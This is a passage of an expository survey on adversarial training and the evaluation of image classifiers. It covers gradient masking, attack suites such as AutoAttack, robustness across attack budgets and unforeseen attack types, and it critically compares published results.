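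*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that success depends on the ability to recover from collapse. Its experiment removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time and ended up robust, while the usual method with a random start failed permanently after about 15,000 batches. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Later fixes include better starting points and a penalty that keeps gradients similar at clean and attacked images. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), these methods still do not adequately explain the mechanism.

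### Training on attacks from other networks

Masking is possible because the network in training influences the attacks it trains on. Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training reduces this influence by taking some of the attacks from other networks whose weights are fixed. The network in training cannot weaken these attacks, and they can still fool it because attacks often transfer between networks.

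Ensemble training was tested against 20 attacks calculated on networks not used in training. For Inception v3, error under the most successful of these attacks fell from 40.8% to 34.0%, while error on unaltered images rose from 22.0% to 23.6%. For a larger network, error under the most successful attack fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. The gradients also became more informative. On the original adversarially trained Inception v3, a one-step attack achieved only 7% of the loss that a multi-step attack found. With ensemble training, it achieved 13% or 18%, depending on how many other networks supplied attacks, compared with 19% on an undefended network.

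The protection works only against attackers who cannot see the network's weights. Attackers who could see the weights succeeded about as often as before when they used several steps or took a random step first. A supporting theorem bounds the error only for future transferred attacks that are not much stronger on average than those used in training.

A 2017 competition tested this approach against attacks devised by other teams. The larger network came first of 70 defences in the opening round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The eventual winner, which built on a different technique, also averaged 95.3% in the final round but fell to 11.8% on some attacks. The defence with the best worst-case result, 53.6%, added random changes to images before passing them to the ensemble-trained network.

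### Threshold filters on handwritten digits

Multi-step training can also produce masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks with PGD and compared gradient-based attacks with attacks that use only the network's predicted labels. The Boundary Attack, for ℓ2 changes, starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The Pointwise Attack is a similar attack for ℓ1 changes. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 images, with budgets of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1. The gradient-based attacks are PGD for ℓ2 and, for ℓ1, a method designed for sparse changes.

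| Trained against | ℓ2, gradient | ℓ2, labels only | ℓ1, gradient | ℓ1, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 78.1 | 14.0 | 66.9 | 15.0 |
| ℓ2 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 70.4 | 89.7 |
| ℓ1 | 53.0 | 69.7 | 78.6 | 91.6 |
| All three, average loss | 77.7 | 64.6 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| All three, worst loss | 75.7 | 59.7 | 72.1 | 69.6 |

The gradient-based attack does more damage than the gradient-free one to the networks trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 alone, as expected, since an attacker who can use gradients has more information. But the gradient-free attack does more damage to the ℓ∞ network, by more than 60 points under ℓ2.

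The explanation lies in the ℓ∞ network's first layer. It learned filters of the form

z = ReLU(a(x − 0.3))

where x is the brightness of a pixel and a is a positive constant. Most MNIST pixels are black, with x = 0. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise them only to 0.3, where the filter's output is still zero, so the filter removes the attack. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels fully white, which activates the filter at each of them. But the filter's slope is zero until a pixel passes 0.3, so the gradient gives almost no indication of which pixels to brighten. The loss surface resembles a step, with flat ground in front of it. An attack that relies on labels doesn't need a slope and finds the step anyway.

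The ℓ∞ network never trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes, so its weakness to them is unsurprising. The networks trained on all three norms are better evidence of a search failure, since the successful attacks stayed inside sets that training had covered. These networks also learned threshold filters, which resist ℓ∞ attacks but keep PGD from finding ℓ1 and ℓ2 weaknesses. Their union accuracy was 49.9% and 52.4%, about half their clean accuracy of 97%. Tramèr and Boneh describe the 52% as accuracy under gradient-free attacks, but their detailed results show that it also includes gradient-based attacks. Gradient masking is therefore only part of the reason for the low score. The conflict between robustness to different norms, which they proved for some data, may also contribute.

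The ℓ∞ network also did better against ℓ2 PGD than the network trained against that attack, scoring 78.1% to the ℓ2 network's 74.7%. Threshold filters would therefore have improved the ℓ2 network by the measure used in training. The ℓ2 network reached a worse solution to its training problem and was far more robust as a result, so a lower loss under the training attack is poor evidence of greater robustness.

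Threshold filters are unusually effective on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are black or white, and the same comparison on CIFAR-10 showed no such reversal. But networks trained on CIFAR-10 still overfitted to a 20-step ℓ1 attack when the setting that controls how many pixels change at each step stayed fixed, so Tramèr and Boneh had to vary it at random during training.

### Testing with several kinds of search

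Neither kind of attack is reliably stronger, so testers now run several and report the union accuracy. On MNIST, the ℓ∞ network had 12.1% accuracy against all the ℓ1 attacks combined, compared with 15.0% against the Pointwise Attack alone.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a standard suite of this kind, and RobustBench uses it to rank defences. It has four parts:

- two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss function;
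- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square regions and uses the network's output scores but no gradients.

Using two loss functions helps when one of them gives a useless gradient, and Square Attack helps when all the gradients are useless. The step size is set automatically, so a defender can't overstate a defence's robustness by choosing it badly.

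Even a strong suite of attacks gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues used a formal verification method to calculate true robust accuracy exactly for two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The network trained with FGSM was 97.5% accurate under PGD, and its true robust accuracy was 96.8%, so PGD missed successful attacks on only 0.7% of images. The exact calculation was too large to complete at ε = 0.3, the budget used in training, or for networks trained on larger images.

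### Attacks designed for a particular defence

A fixed suite can still fail against a defence with an unusual design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradient masking. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists the three forms it takes in such defences, and each has a matching countermeasure:

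- Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker substitutes a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
- Others change the input or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Others run many rounds of computation, so that gradients become extremely large or small. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of variables that avoid the long calculation.

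Attackers design adaptive attacks after studying the defence. These attacks target the whole system, including any step that processes or rejects inputs before classification.

Several signs suggest that a defence needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. For example, one-step attacks may beat multi-step ones, or attacks without access to the network may beat attacks with it, as happened with Inception v3. Researchers began to treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test for gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the list misses some cases. A defence that shows none of the signs may still fail against an attack designed for it.

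### A detector trained on two attacks

Some defences try to detect attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, built a detector that makes a second version of each image by rounding every pixel value to a nearby prime number, up or down according to a secret list of bits. It compares how the image relates to its neighbours in a network's internal features with how the rounded version relates to its own neighbours. An SVM uses the mismatch to classify the image as attacked or clean.

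In one test, they trained the detector only on FGSM and PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and tried it on four others.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Attacks detected (%) | Alarms that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, which seeks the smallest harmful change | 97.5 | 100 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 93.5 | 98 | 89 |
| Rotation and shifting | 95.5 | 99 | 92 |
| Visible patch | 95 | 100 | 90 |

The detector recognised nearly all the new attacks, although an older method, feature squeezing, did slightly better on Square Attack, with 94.5% accuracy. The figures imply that about half the test images were clean and that the detector wrongly flagged 5% to 12% of the clean ones. If one image in a hundred were an attack and the false alarm rate were 10%, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

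These four attacks were designed to fool the classifier without accounting for the detector, so the test shows that unfamiliar attacks leave traces like those of familiar ones when nobody tries to hide them. In a separate test, Kaul and colleagues simulated attackers who knew the detector's design but not its secret bits. These attackers tried to fool the classifier while keeping the image's features close to the original's, on average across guesses about the bits. Detection accuracy was 84% to 90% across three image collections.

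That is a more demanding test, but it does not show how the detector would perform if the bits leaked. The attackers also aimed for similar features rather than directly for a low score from the SVM that makes the decision. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who uses gradients needs a smooth substitute for it. A poor substitute weakens the attack and makes the detector look more robust than it is.

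## Attacks stronger or weaker than the one assumed

Even a perfect search covers only the budget that the defender chose, and attackers can use a different one. If they make larger changes, the classifier may lose accuracy under attack. If they make smaller changes or none, the defender may have given up accuracy on clean inputs for protection that wasn't needed.

### Security evaluation curves

Testers can see both errors by plotting accuracy against attack strength. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of adversarial machine learning, calls this plot a security evaluation curve. Zhou and colleagues' table of AD-SVM results at increasing attack strengths gives the same kind of information. Biggio and colleagues plotted a curve for PDF malware detectors that raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. It showed the share of malicious files that each detector missed as the attacker added up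 to 50 keywords. The point with no added keywords is the ordinary test of a detector. SVMs with curved boundaries withstood the attack better than linear ones.

For an image classifier, let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes it mislabel image x, with d(x) = 0 if the label is already wrong. The robust accuracy at budget ε is then:

ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε

Suppose that on five images, network A has distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 20 brightness levels, and network B has 3, 9, 9, 9 and 9. At a budget of 8, A scores 40% and B scores 80%. At a budget of 16, A scores 20% and B scores zero. Someone who tested only at a budget of 8 would conclude that B was twice as robust as A.

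Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared 30 published defences and found that their ranking can change with the attack budget. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one network scored 71.1% under AutoAttack and another 58.9%, but their order reversed at larger budgets. Across all the ℓ2 budgets tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. For ℓ∞ attacks, they found only one pair of defences whose order reversed beyond the standard budget. The usual ℓ∞ ranking may therefore be a fair guide to which defences withstand somewhat larger attacks, though it does not show how much accuracy they keep.

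Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the area under the curve so that they don't have to choose a budget. This area equals the average of d(x), so the ranking weights every budget equally, like a flat prior in expected-loss training. They advise defenders to also look at the part of the curve that matters for their application.

A curve of accuracy against the size of the attacker's changes is only as reliable as the attacks used to produce it. If accuracy stays above zero even for very large changes, the attack has probably failed to find changes that work, as *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a separate curve for the attacker's effort, measured in search steps or queries to the model. Two defences may both fall to zero accuracy at the same size of change, one after 10 steps and the other after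 100.

### Five training budgets, five test budgets

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu measured the effect of a mismatched budget. They trained five copies of ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. One had no adversarial training (a budget of 0), and the others trained against PGD with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 brightness levels. They tested each copy at all five budgets with 20-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

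| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

The last column shows how much accuracy networks lose when trained against attacks that are too weak, and the first column how much they lose when trained against attacks that are too strong. The figures show accuracy declining gradually as the mismatch grows, which is a milder claim than Hou and Liu's conclusion that robustness learned at one budget generalises poorly to others. The network trained at 4/255 scores 36.57% against attacks twice as large, which is 85% of what the network trained at that larger budget achieves. Even the network trained at 1/255 scores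 51.01% against attacks four times as large, while the undefended network scores almost nothing.

Networks trained on perturbations much smaller than those they are tested on fare even worse against a stronger search. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the networks trained at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 reach 7.1%, 18.0%, 26.8% and 31.3% accuracy. The 4/255 network again has about 86% of the accuracy of the network trained at 8/255, but the 1/255 network has only 23%, down from 48% under PGD.

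These figures give another break-even probability. Suppose every input is either clean or attacked at 8/255. Training at 8/255 instead of 1/255 lowers accuracy by 9.0 points on clean images and raises it by 24.2 points under AutoAttack, so it gives higher average accuracy if more than about 27% of inputs are attacked. It gives higher average accuracy than training at 4/255 if more than about 50% are attacked.

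In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) attribute the loss of accuracy from training against too strong an attack to overlap between classes. They show a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird that a change of 8/255 can turn into an image of a deer. A network that labels every image within that distance "bird" must mislabel such deer in testing.

Training can also fail outright if the budget is too large. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network at 24/255, and it scored 10.9% on clean images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. When they raised the budget gradually from zero over the first 50 passes through the data, the network reached 58.4% on clean images and 41.1% under attack at 8/255. The first failure was therefore partly due to how training began, and some of the apparent loss of accuracy from training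 against strong attacks is avoidable.

### A network that takes the budget as an input

Hou and Liu propose a single network that adjusts itself to a stated budget. It does so in three steps:

1. It turns ε into a longer list of numbers, the sines and cosines of ε multiplied by various random frequencies. Similar budgets produce similar lists, which helps the network handle budgets between those it trained on.
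2. A small additional network converts this list into two numbers, Γ and B, for each channel of the main network. A channel is one of the feature maps that a layer computes from the image.
3. The main network replaces each channel's output F(x) with (1 + Γ(ε))·F(x) + B(ε).

The additional parts increase the parameter count by 4.6%, and the adjustments are slight. In the first layer, the reported multiplier 1 + Γ falls from 1.03 for clean images to 1.00 at 8/255.

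During training, a randomly drawn budget sets the strength of the PGD attack and is also given to the network as an input. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the budget is zero with probability 3/7 and otherwise equally likely to be 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. An ordinary network can also train on random budgets without receiving them as an input. The table compares the two networks' accuracy under PGD, in per cent.

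| Network | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random budgets | 87.6 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 67.0 | 39.2 | 71.2 |
| Conditional, true budget as input | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 | 74.7 |
| Conditional, 8/255 as input | 87.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 | 45.2 | 73.1 |
| Conditional, zero as input | 93.9 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 44.9 | 11.7 | 62.3 |

Plain training on random budgets gives results similar to training at 4/255, with slightly lower clean accuracy and slightly more robustness at 8/255. The conditional network does clearly better both on clean images and at 8/255 when the tester supplies the true budget. Some of its advantage on clean images may arise because its training sampled them more often.

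Knowing the true budget helps mainly on clean images. If the defender always enters 8/255, the average drops by only 1.5 points, and accuracy at 4/255 is higher than with the correct input. Underestimating the budget is far more harmful, since entering zero reduces accuracy at 8/255 to 11.7%. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network needs the budget as an input and leave estimating it to future work. Attackers do not reveal their budget, and they could also try to fool a program that estimates it from the image.

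Their test on budgets absent from training has the same limitation. For attacks of 5, 6 and 7/255, they set the network's budget input to 8/255, the next larger budget it had trained on. The network scored 64.0%, 57.6% and 51.4%, about three or four points above an ordinary network trained at 8/255. This is good evidence that the network interpolates between budgets, but all three budgets are smaller than the largest one used in training.

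The results are also worse under AutoAttack, a stronger search. At 8/255, the conditional network scored 25.3%, less than ordinary networks trained at either 8/255 or 4/255. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, the conditional version scored 24.5% and the ordinary version trained at 8/255 scored 37.5%. These figures contradict Hou and Liu's statement that their method matches or beats the best ordinary network at every budget and under every attack. Averaged over the five budgets, the larger conditional network scored 66.8% when given the true budget as input, while an ordinary one trained at 4/255 scored 69.9% without that information.

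At 8/255, the smaller conditional network's accuracy was 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a 12-point drop for the ordinary network trained at that budget. PGD probably missed more of the conditional network's weaknesses, so the PGD results overstate its advantage.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, the method fell short even under PGD. The larger conditional network scored 21.82% at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for the ordinary network trained at that budget. The smaller one was within three points of its matched counterpart at 8/255 but more than five points behind it on clean images.

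### Budgets for individual examples

Some training images lie close to another class and others lie far from any, so a single budget can be too large for the first kind and needlessly small for the second. Balaji and colleagues therefore give each image its own budget. After an initial period with a common budget, they test each image at a slightly larger one. If PGD cannot change the label at the larger budget, the image's budget goes up. If PGD can change the label even at the current budget, the budget goes down. Otherwise, it stays the same.

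With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 83.2% to 87.3% and lowered accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255 from 42.4% to 41.2%. On ImageNet, they compared individual budgets with a fixed training budget of 16/255, using attacks that aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent.

| Training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
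|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 51.0 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 35.8 |
| Individual budgets | 62.7 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 39.9 | 22.7 |

The two curves cross between 8/255 and 12/255. Individual budgets do better against weak attacks but 13 points worse against the strongest, so a defender still has to judge which attacks are likely. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes the method's benefit to giving hard images smaller budgets, which keeps the network from fitting them too closely. But an attacker has no reason to use smaller perturbations on these images, since they are the easiest to push into another class.

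Ding and colleagues also fit the budget to each image, but they try to protect the hard ones. Their max-margin adversarial (MMA) training uses the distance d(x) to the decision boundary, which they call the margin. It minimises

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)), over correctly classified images

plus the ordinary loss on misclassified ones. Images with margins above d_max need no further work. To estimate d(x), the method runs PGD and then searches along the line from the original image through the attacked one for the point where the label changes. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the nearest such point, with a suitable step size, increases the margin. The search may not find the nearest point, so in practice the guarantee is approximate.

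The same analysis shows that adversarial training with a fixed budget ε increases a lower bound on an image's margin if ε is smaller than that margin. If ε is larger, training increases only an upper bound, so the margin itself may not grow. In an ℓ2 experiment on CIFAR-10, 37.8% of sampled training images had margins below 0.05 after training with a fixed budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

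The next table gives their accuracies in per cent under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The average covers clean images and eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with separate terms for accuracy and robustness.

| Training | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.1 | 46.5 | 12.3 | 1.6 | 27.3 |
| PGD at 16/255 | 68.9 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 7.0 | 28.3 |
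| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 4.8 | 29.4 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 52.9 | 18.2 | 3.6 | 30.5 |

MMA training nearly matched the clean accuracy of PGD training at 8/255 and was 6.6 points more accurate against attacks twice that size. But TRADES, which does not fit a budget to each image, had the highest average. These tests used PGD and attacks transferred from other networks. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, MMA did not improve on standard adversarial training, according to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024). That paper's method sets each image's budget with a fixed formula instead of a search, and gives larger budgets to images that are already robust.

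DyART, a later margin method, has done better under strong attacks. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes it as combining the ordinary classification loss with a term that enlarges margins. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, a DyART network scored 64.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and ranked fifth of 20 by area under the ℓ∞ curve. The 20 networks also differ in architecture and training data, so DyART's rank cannot be credited to larger margins alone.

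### Rejecting inputs beyond the budget

A classifier that can decline to answer does not have to label every altered image correctly. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) uses this option to extend protection to perturbations larger than those used in training. A network gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. Ordinary adversarial training makes the network highly confident in the correct class up to the edge of the perturbation set but does not constrain its predictions outside it, so attacks often succeed just past the edge.

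Stutz and colleagues instead train the network to become less confident as the change grows. For a change δ within the budget, the target is a mixture. A share λ of the probability goes to the correct class, and the network spreads the rest equally over all classes:

λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^10

An unaltered image has λ = 1. At a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.35, which gives the correct class a target probability of 0.41 with ten classes. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001 and the target is almost uniform. This is meant to keep the network's confidence low outside the budget too, where it has had no training.

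After training, they choose a confidence threshold that 99% of correctly classified clean images pass, and the classifier rejects any input below it. The ordinary adversarially trained networks could also reject inputs. An attack now has to produce a wrong label with high confidence, so they designed their attacks to do this. They ran seven kinds of attack, many with repeated starts, and kept the most successful result for each image. The table gives the error in per cent among inputs that pass the threshold, first at the training budget and then at a larger one. SVHN contains photographed house numbers.

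| Images | Budgets | Ordinary adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3, then 0.4 | 1.7, then 100.0 | 7.4, then 11.9 |
| SVHN | 0.03, then 0.06 | 48.3, then 87.1 | 39.1, then 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 59.9, then 90.3 | 68.4, then 92.4 |

On MNIST, the ordinary network made almost no errors at first, but misclassified every image when the attack budget rose by a third. Threshold filters like those Tramèr and Boneh found would explain this. Rejection solved most of the problem on MNIST and part of it on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, it gave no protection against the larger attacks, although the network that used it had an error of 10.1% on clean images before any rejection, compared with 19.4% for the ordinary network.

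Using several attacks greatly increased the measured error in these tests. On SVHN at the training budget, the most successful single attack caused an error of 23.6%, while all the attacks together caused 39.1%. The method also depends on rejection. When Scionis and colleagues tested Stutz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by its labels alone, without rejection, its accuracy at 8/255 was zero.

The error in the table includes no penalty for rejection. That suits a filter that quarantines suspicious email, since the spammer fails whether the filter rejects the message or labels it as spam. It is less suitable when an attacker benefits from making a system reject legitimate inputs. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a penalty that stays the same or falls as the change to the input gets larger, so rejecting a barely altered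 image can add more to the loss than rejecting a heavily altered one. The paper's method rejects an input when small further changes alter the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the total loss by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, under attacks that adapted to the defence, including some absent from training.

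## Attacks of a different type

An attack of a different type can perturb inputs in directions that training never covered, whereas a larger budget allows bigger perturbations in the same directions as before. Accuracy under the attack used in training may not reveal this weakness at any budget.

### Thirty-two attacks on the same network

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained copies of the image network ResNet-50 on 100 classes from ImageNet. Each copy trained against one type of attack with one maximum budget. They then tested every copy against 32 attacks, which covered five types at six or seven budgets each:

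- ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks change pixel values directly.
- JPEG attacks use the way JPEG compression describes each small block of an image, as a mixture of wave patterns. The attacker changes the strength of each pattern by up to ε, then converts the result back to pixels.
- Elastic attacks warp the image by moving each pixel a short distance, with neighbouring pixels moving together.

These budgets have different units, so a budget of 4 means something different for warping than for brightness. Kang and colleagues matched the ranges by their effects. At the smallest budget for each type, a network trained against the attack was about as accurate under attack as an ordinary network was on clean images. The largest budget either substantially reduced the accuracy of even networks trained against the attack or altered images enough to confuse people. Each budget in between was double the one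 before. When Kang and colleagues deliberately used mismatched ranges, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full results.

Matching the smallest and largest budgets of two attack types does not match the budgets in between, so Kang and colleagues drew only conclusions that do not depend on how those budgets line up. For example, training against elastic attacks with a budget of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all the other types.

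The study does not explain the loss. One plausible reason is that warping only rearranges an image's existing brightness values. It barely changes a patch of clear sky, whereas an ℓ∞ attacker can add any faint pattern there. Elastic training therefore does little to train a network to ignore faint patterns, and may lead it to rely on them if they survive warping better than exact shapes do. Kang and colleagues also doubted that their search had fully solved the elastic problem, so these networks may not have been trained on the worst warps.

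ℓ2 training did slightly better overall than ℓ∞ training. Networks trained with ℓ2 budgets of 300 to 4,800 were slightly less accurate against ℓ∞ attacks than networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets of 1 to 16 brightness levels, but more accurate against every other type of attack.

The sizes of the sets may explain this. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and changing each by r gives a Euclidean length of r√150,528, or about 388r. The ℓ2 set with a budget of 4,800 therefore contains every change of at most 12.4 levels per number, 77% of the matching ℓ∞ budget of 16. It also contains concentrated changes, such as raising about 350 of the numbers from 0 to 255. But the ℓ∞ set with a budget of 16 is certain to contain an ℓ2 change only if the change's Euclidean length is at most 16. By this argument, preparing for the ℓ2 attacker covers most of what the ℓ∞ attacker can do, but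 not the reverse.

### ImageNet-UA

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of comparison into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, which tests a network against six types of attack that the defender must not use in training. Three are the ℓ1, elastic and JPEG attacks. The other three add fog, snowflakes or Gabor noise (a texture of small striped patches), and the attacker searches for the most harmful version of each.

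The benchmark's score compares a network with specialists. For attack type A and six budgets ε₁ to ε₆, it is:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ accuracy(A, εₖ) / Σ best accuracy(A, εₖ)

The best accuracy is the highest that adversarial training against A itself achieved at that budget. A score of 100 means the network withstands A as well as networks trained against it. Averaging over six budgets matters because a network trained against ℓ2 attacks looked robust to small elastic changes but failed against large ones.

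Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks, again on 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives some of their results. The last column shows the average score over the six unforeseen attack types.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unforeseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
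| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Even moderate ℓ∞ adversarial training tripled the average score against unforeseen attacks. But raising the ℓ∞ budget from 4 to 16 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points and lowered the unforeseen score by 5. A defender who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would therefore have chosen the network that was weaker against unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues conclude that strong ℓ∞ training fits ℓ∞ changes at the expense of others. Lower clean accuracy accounts for part of the decline, because a network that mislabels more clean images has fewer correct labels to lose under attack. It cannot account for all of it, because between budgets of 4 and 32 the ℓ2 score fell by more than two fifths and clean accuracy by only about a sixth.

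The best average, 50.7, is still far below the scores of specialist networks. For each attack type, at least one network scored above 80. Some gains also came without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised a ResNet-50's unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

### A larger set of attacks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the benchmark in 2023 and kept the paper's title. The revision has 19 attacks and uses eight for its main score. Four of the eight, JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor, come from the earlier version. The four new ones overlay wood-grain rings (Wood) or coloured polygons (Kaleidoscope), shift colours within horizontal bars (Glitch), or make blocks of the image coarser (Pixel). Each attack has a list of settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and PGD searches for the most harmful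 settings within a budget. This is much the same search method as in ordinary adversarial training, so the results are better evidence about the effect of the type of change. A study checked that people could still recognise the altered images.

The new score, UA2, is a network's accuracy averaged over the eight attacks at a medium budget. It no longer compares the network with specialists. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six networks on the full ImageNet collection, with four of the eight attacks shown separately. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. DINOv2 is a large transformer that was first trained on unlabelled images.

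| Network and training | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 at 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 0.3 | 15.4 |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 8.1 | 27.1 |
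| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 16.1 | 4.0 |
| DINOv2, ordinary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 14.2 |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training because it gives a higher UA2 score, but for ResNet-50 the whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Averaged over the other seven attacks, the ℓ∞ network scores 10.4% and the ℓ2 network 10.2%. JPEG represents an image with wave patterns, which are roughly a rotated set of axes for the same image. Rotation preserves Euclidean length but not the largest single change, which may be why ℓ2 training covers this attack better. The advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-10 when networks trained on a far larger, artificially generated version of the dataset, with the ℓ2 network scoring 51.2% and the ℓ∞ network 51.5%. However, the budgets for these networks were also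 smaller than in the comparison without generated data.

ℓ∞ training has remained common in any case. The four robust networks that *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used to create its test images had all trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255.

ConvNeXt-V2 misclassifies every image under the ℓ∞ attack, yet its UA2 score is nearly twice that of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. Kaufmann and colleagues take such cases as evidence that robustness to norm-bounded attacks and robustness to unforeseen ones are correlated but distinct. The two networks also differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison does not show that ℓ∞ training is useless. ℓ∞ training raised ResNet-50's UA2 score from 1.6% to 10.0%. On CIFAR-10, combining it with PixMix, another way of altering training images, raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1% and also improved clean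 accuracy.

UA2 is an equally weighted average over eight attacks, so it can hide opposite weaknesses. DINOv2 and the ℓ∞-trained ViT have similar scores, but DINOv2 does far better against Kaleidoscope and the ViT does far better against JPEG. An attacker free to choose any of the eight would hold DINOv2 to at most 14.2% and the ViT to at most 8.1%, their lowest scores on a single attack. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) measured worst-case performance directly for 16 defended networks, using nine attack types at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, all 16 did worse than random guessing. Some of these attacks were very strong, so the result partly reflects attack strength as well as type. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead studies updating a network as new types of attack appear.

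### What the trained attack predicts

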